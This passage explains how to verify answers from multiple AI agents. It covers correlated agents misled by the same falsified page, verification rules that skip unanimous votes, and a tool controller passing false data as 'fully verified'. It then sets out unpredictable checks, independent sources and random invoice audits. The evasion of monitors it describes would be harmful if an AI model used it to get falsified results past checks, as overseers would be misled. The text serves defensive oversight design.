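Agreement among agents can make matters worse. If several agents read the same falsified page, they may all give the same wrong answer. Kurni studies when it is better to check cases with a close vote than cases chosen at random. A rule that checked only close votes would skip a unanimous one, so the false answer would pass. Basu warns that someone who controls a tool could feed it false data and still get a "fully verified" mark.

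A check can still work if the other person cannot predict it, or cannot pass it without supplying the right value. Freivalds's test of a matrix product is unpredictable if the agent chooses the random numbers after receiving the answer. The agent can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and wrong factors will fail no matter who supplies them. If a fact has no such test, the agent needs a source that the other person does not control, such as the company's own copy of the purchase order.

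Random spot checks against such a source also help, because they do not depend on a value looking suspicious. If an agent fully checks a random 5% of invoices, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 falsified invoices. It has only a 5% chance of catching a single falsified invoice, so it should also check the largest payments every time.
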